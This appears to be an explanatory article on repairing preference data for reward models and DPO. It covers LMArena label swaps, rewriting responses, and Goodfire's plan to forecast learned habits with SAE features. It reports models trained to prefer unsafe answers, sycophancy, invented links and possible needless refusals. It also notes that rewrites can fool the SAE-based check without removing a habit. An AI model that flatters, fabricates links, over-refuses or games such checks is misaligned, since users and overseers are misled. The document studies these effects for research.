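Movva and colleagues tested relabelling on the votes against refusals in LMArena. They confirmed that in pairs with high values of the refusal feature, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often produced unsafe content. They then swapped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values and trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B on the relabelled data.

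The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Swapping 1,000 labels raised the score to 46.2% without significantly changing performance on the other parts of the test, such as mathematics and instruction-following. The paper's abstract reports this gain of 37 percentage points as 37%.

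That is a large effect for a small edit, but at 46.2% the reward model still gets most of the safety questions wrong. The experiment also tests only the reward model, and a chat model trained with it, or trained with DPO on the same pairs, might improve less. The researchers don't compare swapping with deletion, or report separately whether the new reward model favours needless refusals. That risk would grow with the number of swaps, because pairs further down the ranking are less likely to involve a request that deserves a refusal.

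The same 1,000 swaps changed the chatbot ranking that LMArena calculates from the votes. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer that trains and evaluates models on the same kind of votes could therefore mistake a loss of safety for progress.

Some unpopular properties are not candidates for relabelling, because people can reasonably disagree about them. In Community Alignment, voters generally disliked answers written in paragraphs instead of lists, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Instead of relabelling the data, Movva and colleagues fitted a separate preference for this feature for each frequent annotator. With 16 conversations from each annotator, this improved predictions of their other votes slightly but significantly.

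### Which response to rewrite

Removing the joke from the egg pair's chosen response has the same effect in the table as adding one to the rejected response, but only if the model treats both jokes as the same concept. If the new joke is about a goblin stealing the salt, DPO may still teach the model to favour goblins that guard pans. Rewriting the chosen response removes the unwanted text, so it is safer for a specific phrase or a harmful instruction.

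Earlier results suggest that both the chosen and the rejected responses matter. In the formula Blank and colleagues used to predict sycophancy, halving the sycophancy of the model that writes the chosen responses has the same effect as doubling that of the model that writes the rejected ones. However, they changed the models that wrote whole datasets, a much cruder edit than rewriting individual responses. The results from Wang, Wang and colleagues support starting with the chosen response, at least for prompts like those in the training data.

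Rewriting can also teach the model something unintended. If one language model rewrites only the chosen responses, the phrases it tends to use will appear on only one side of each pair, and DPO will reward them. Bhalla and colleagues avoided this with the planted traits by having GPT-4.1-mini write both responses. A developer repairing real data this way would have to preserve the differences that were worth learning. If the rewriting model corrected the boiling time in the rejected response, the pair would no longer teach the right answer. The two responses would also be more alike, which increases the risk that DPO makes the chosen response less likely.

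Goodfire hopes to reduce invented links partly by rewriting data. For a model without web access, it would be better to rewrite the chosen responses to name the organization and leave out the address than to replace each broken address with a working one. The model can't check addresses while it writes, so training on working links could still teach it to give links and then make them up.

Some lessons may survive any rewrite of the text, as the hidden preferences in the Phantom Transfer experiments survived paraphrasing.

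### Forecasting again before training

Goodfire wants to use its forecasts to check such rewrites before training. The developer would forecast what the original dataset teaches, rewrite the pairs behind an unwanted habit, and run the new pairs through the SFT checkpoint to get a second forecast. If that forecast still showed the habit, or showed a new one, the developer would revise the pairs and check again, starting DPO only when the forecast looked right. Each round would need activations for only the rewritten pairs, which takes far less compute than a training run. Goodfire also says Silico can generate additional data in response to a problem, and the same check would apply to those pairs.

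This is on Goodfire's roadmap, and the June post and paper report no results for it. The R² of 0.9 is encouraging, but it was measured across different concepts within one dataset. The loop depends on whether editing the data changes the forecast for a concept in a way that predicts the change in the trained model.

The link filter gives an indirect reason to be cautious about a second forecast. After the filter removed the pairs with links in the chosen response, a second forecast based on links alone would have predicted no increase, or even a decrease. After DPO, the model still gave far more broken links than before. Goodfire's concept scores might have done better than a count of links if they had picked up a related habit, such as writing long lists of resources. The fan-fiction filter would also be difficult to assess this way, because the second forecast would cover the preference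 data but not what the model had already learned from supervised fine-tuning.

A developer who keeps revising the text until the forecast improves is selecting rewrites by their effect on the SAE's features. Some of these rewrites will have changed only the wording that the features respond to, without removing the habit. A second SAE, or a direct test such as a text search, would help to identify them.

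To test the loop, a researcher could have a language model rewrite the pairs behind several habits, record the second forecast for each habit, and then train one model on the original data and another on the edited data. Training a third on pairs that the same language model had rewritten without trying to remove anything would show how much of the change came from the rewriting itself.
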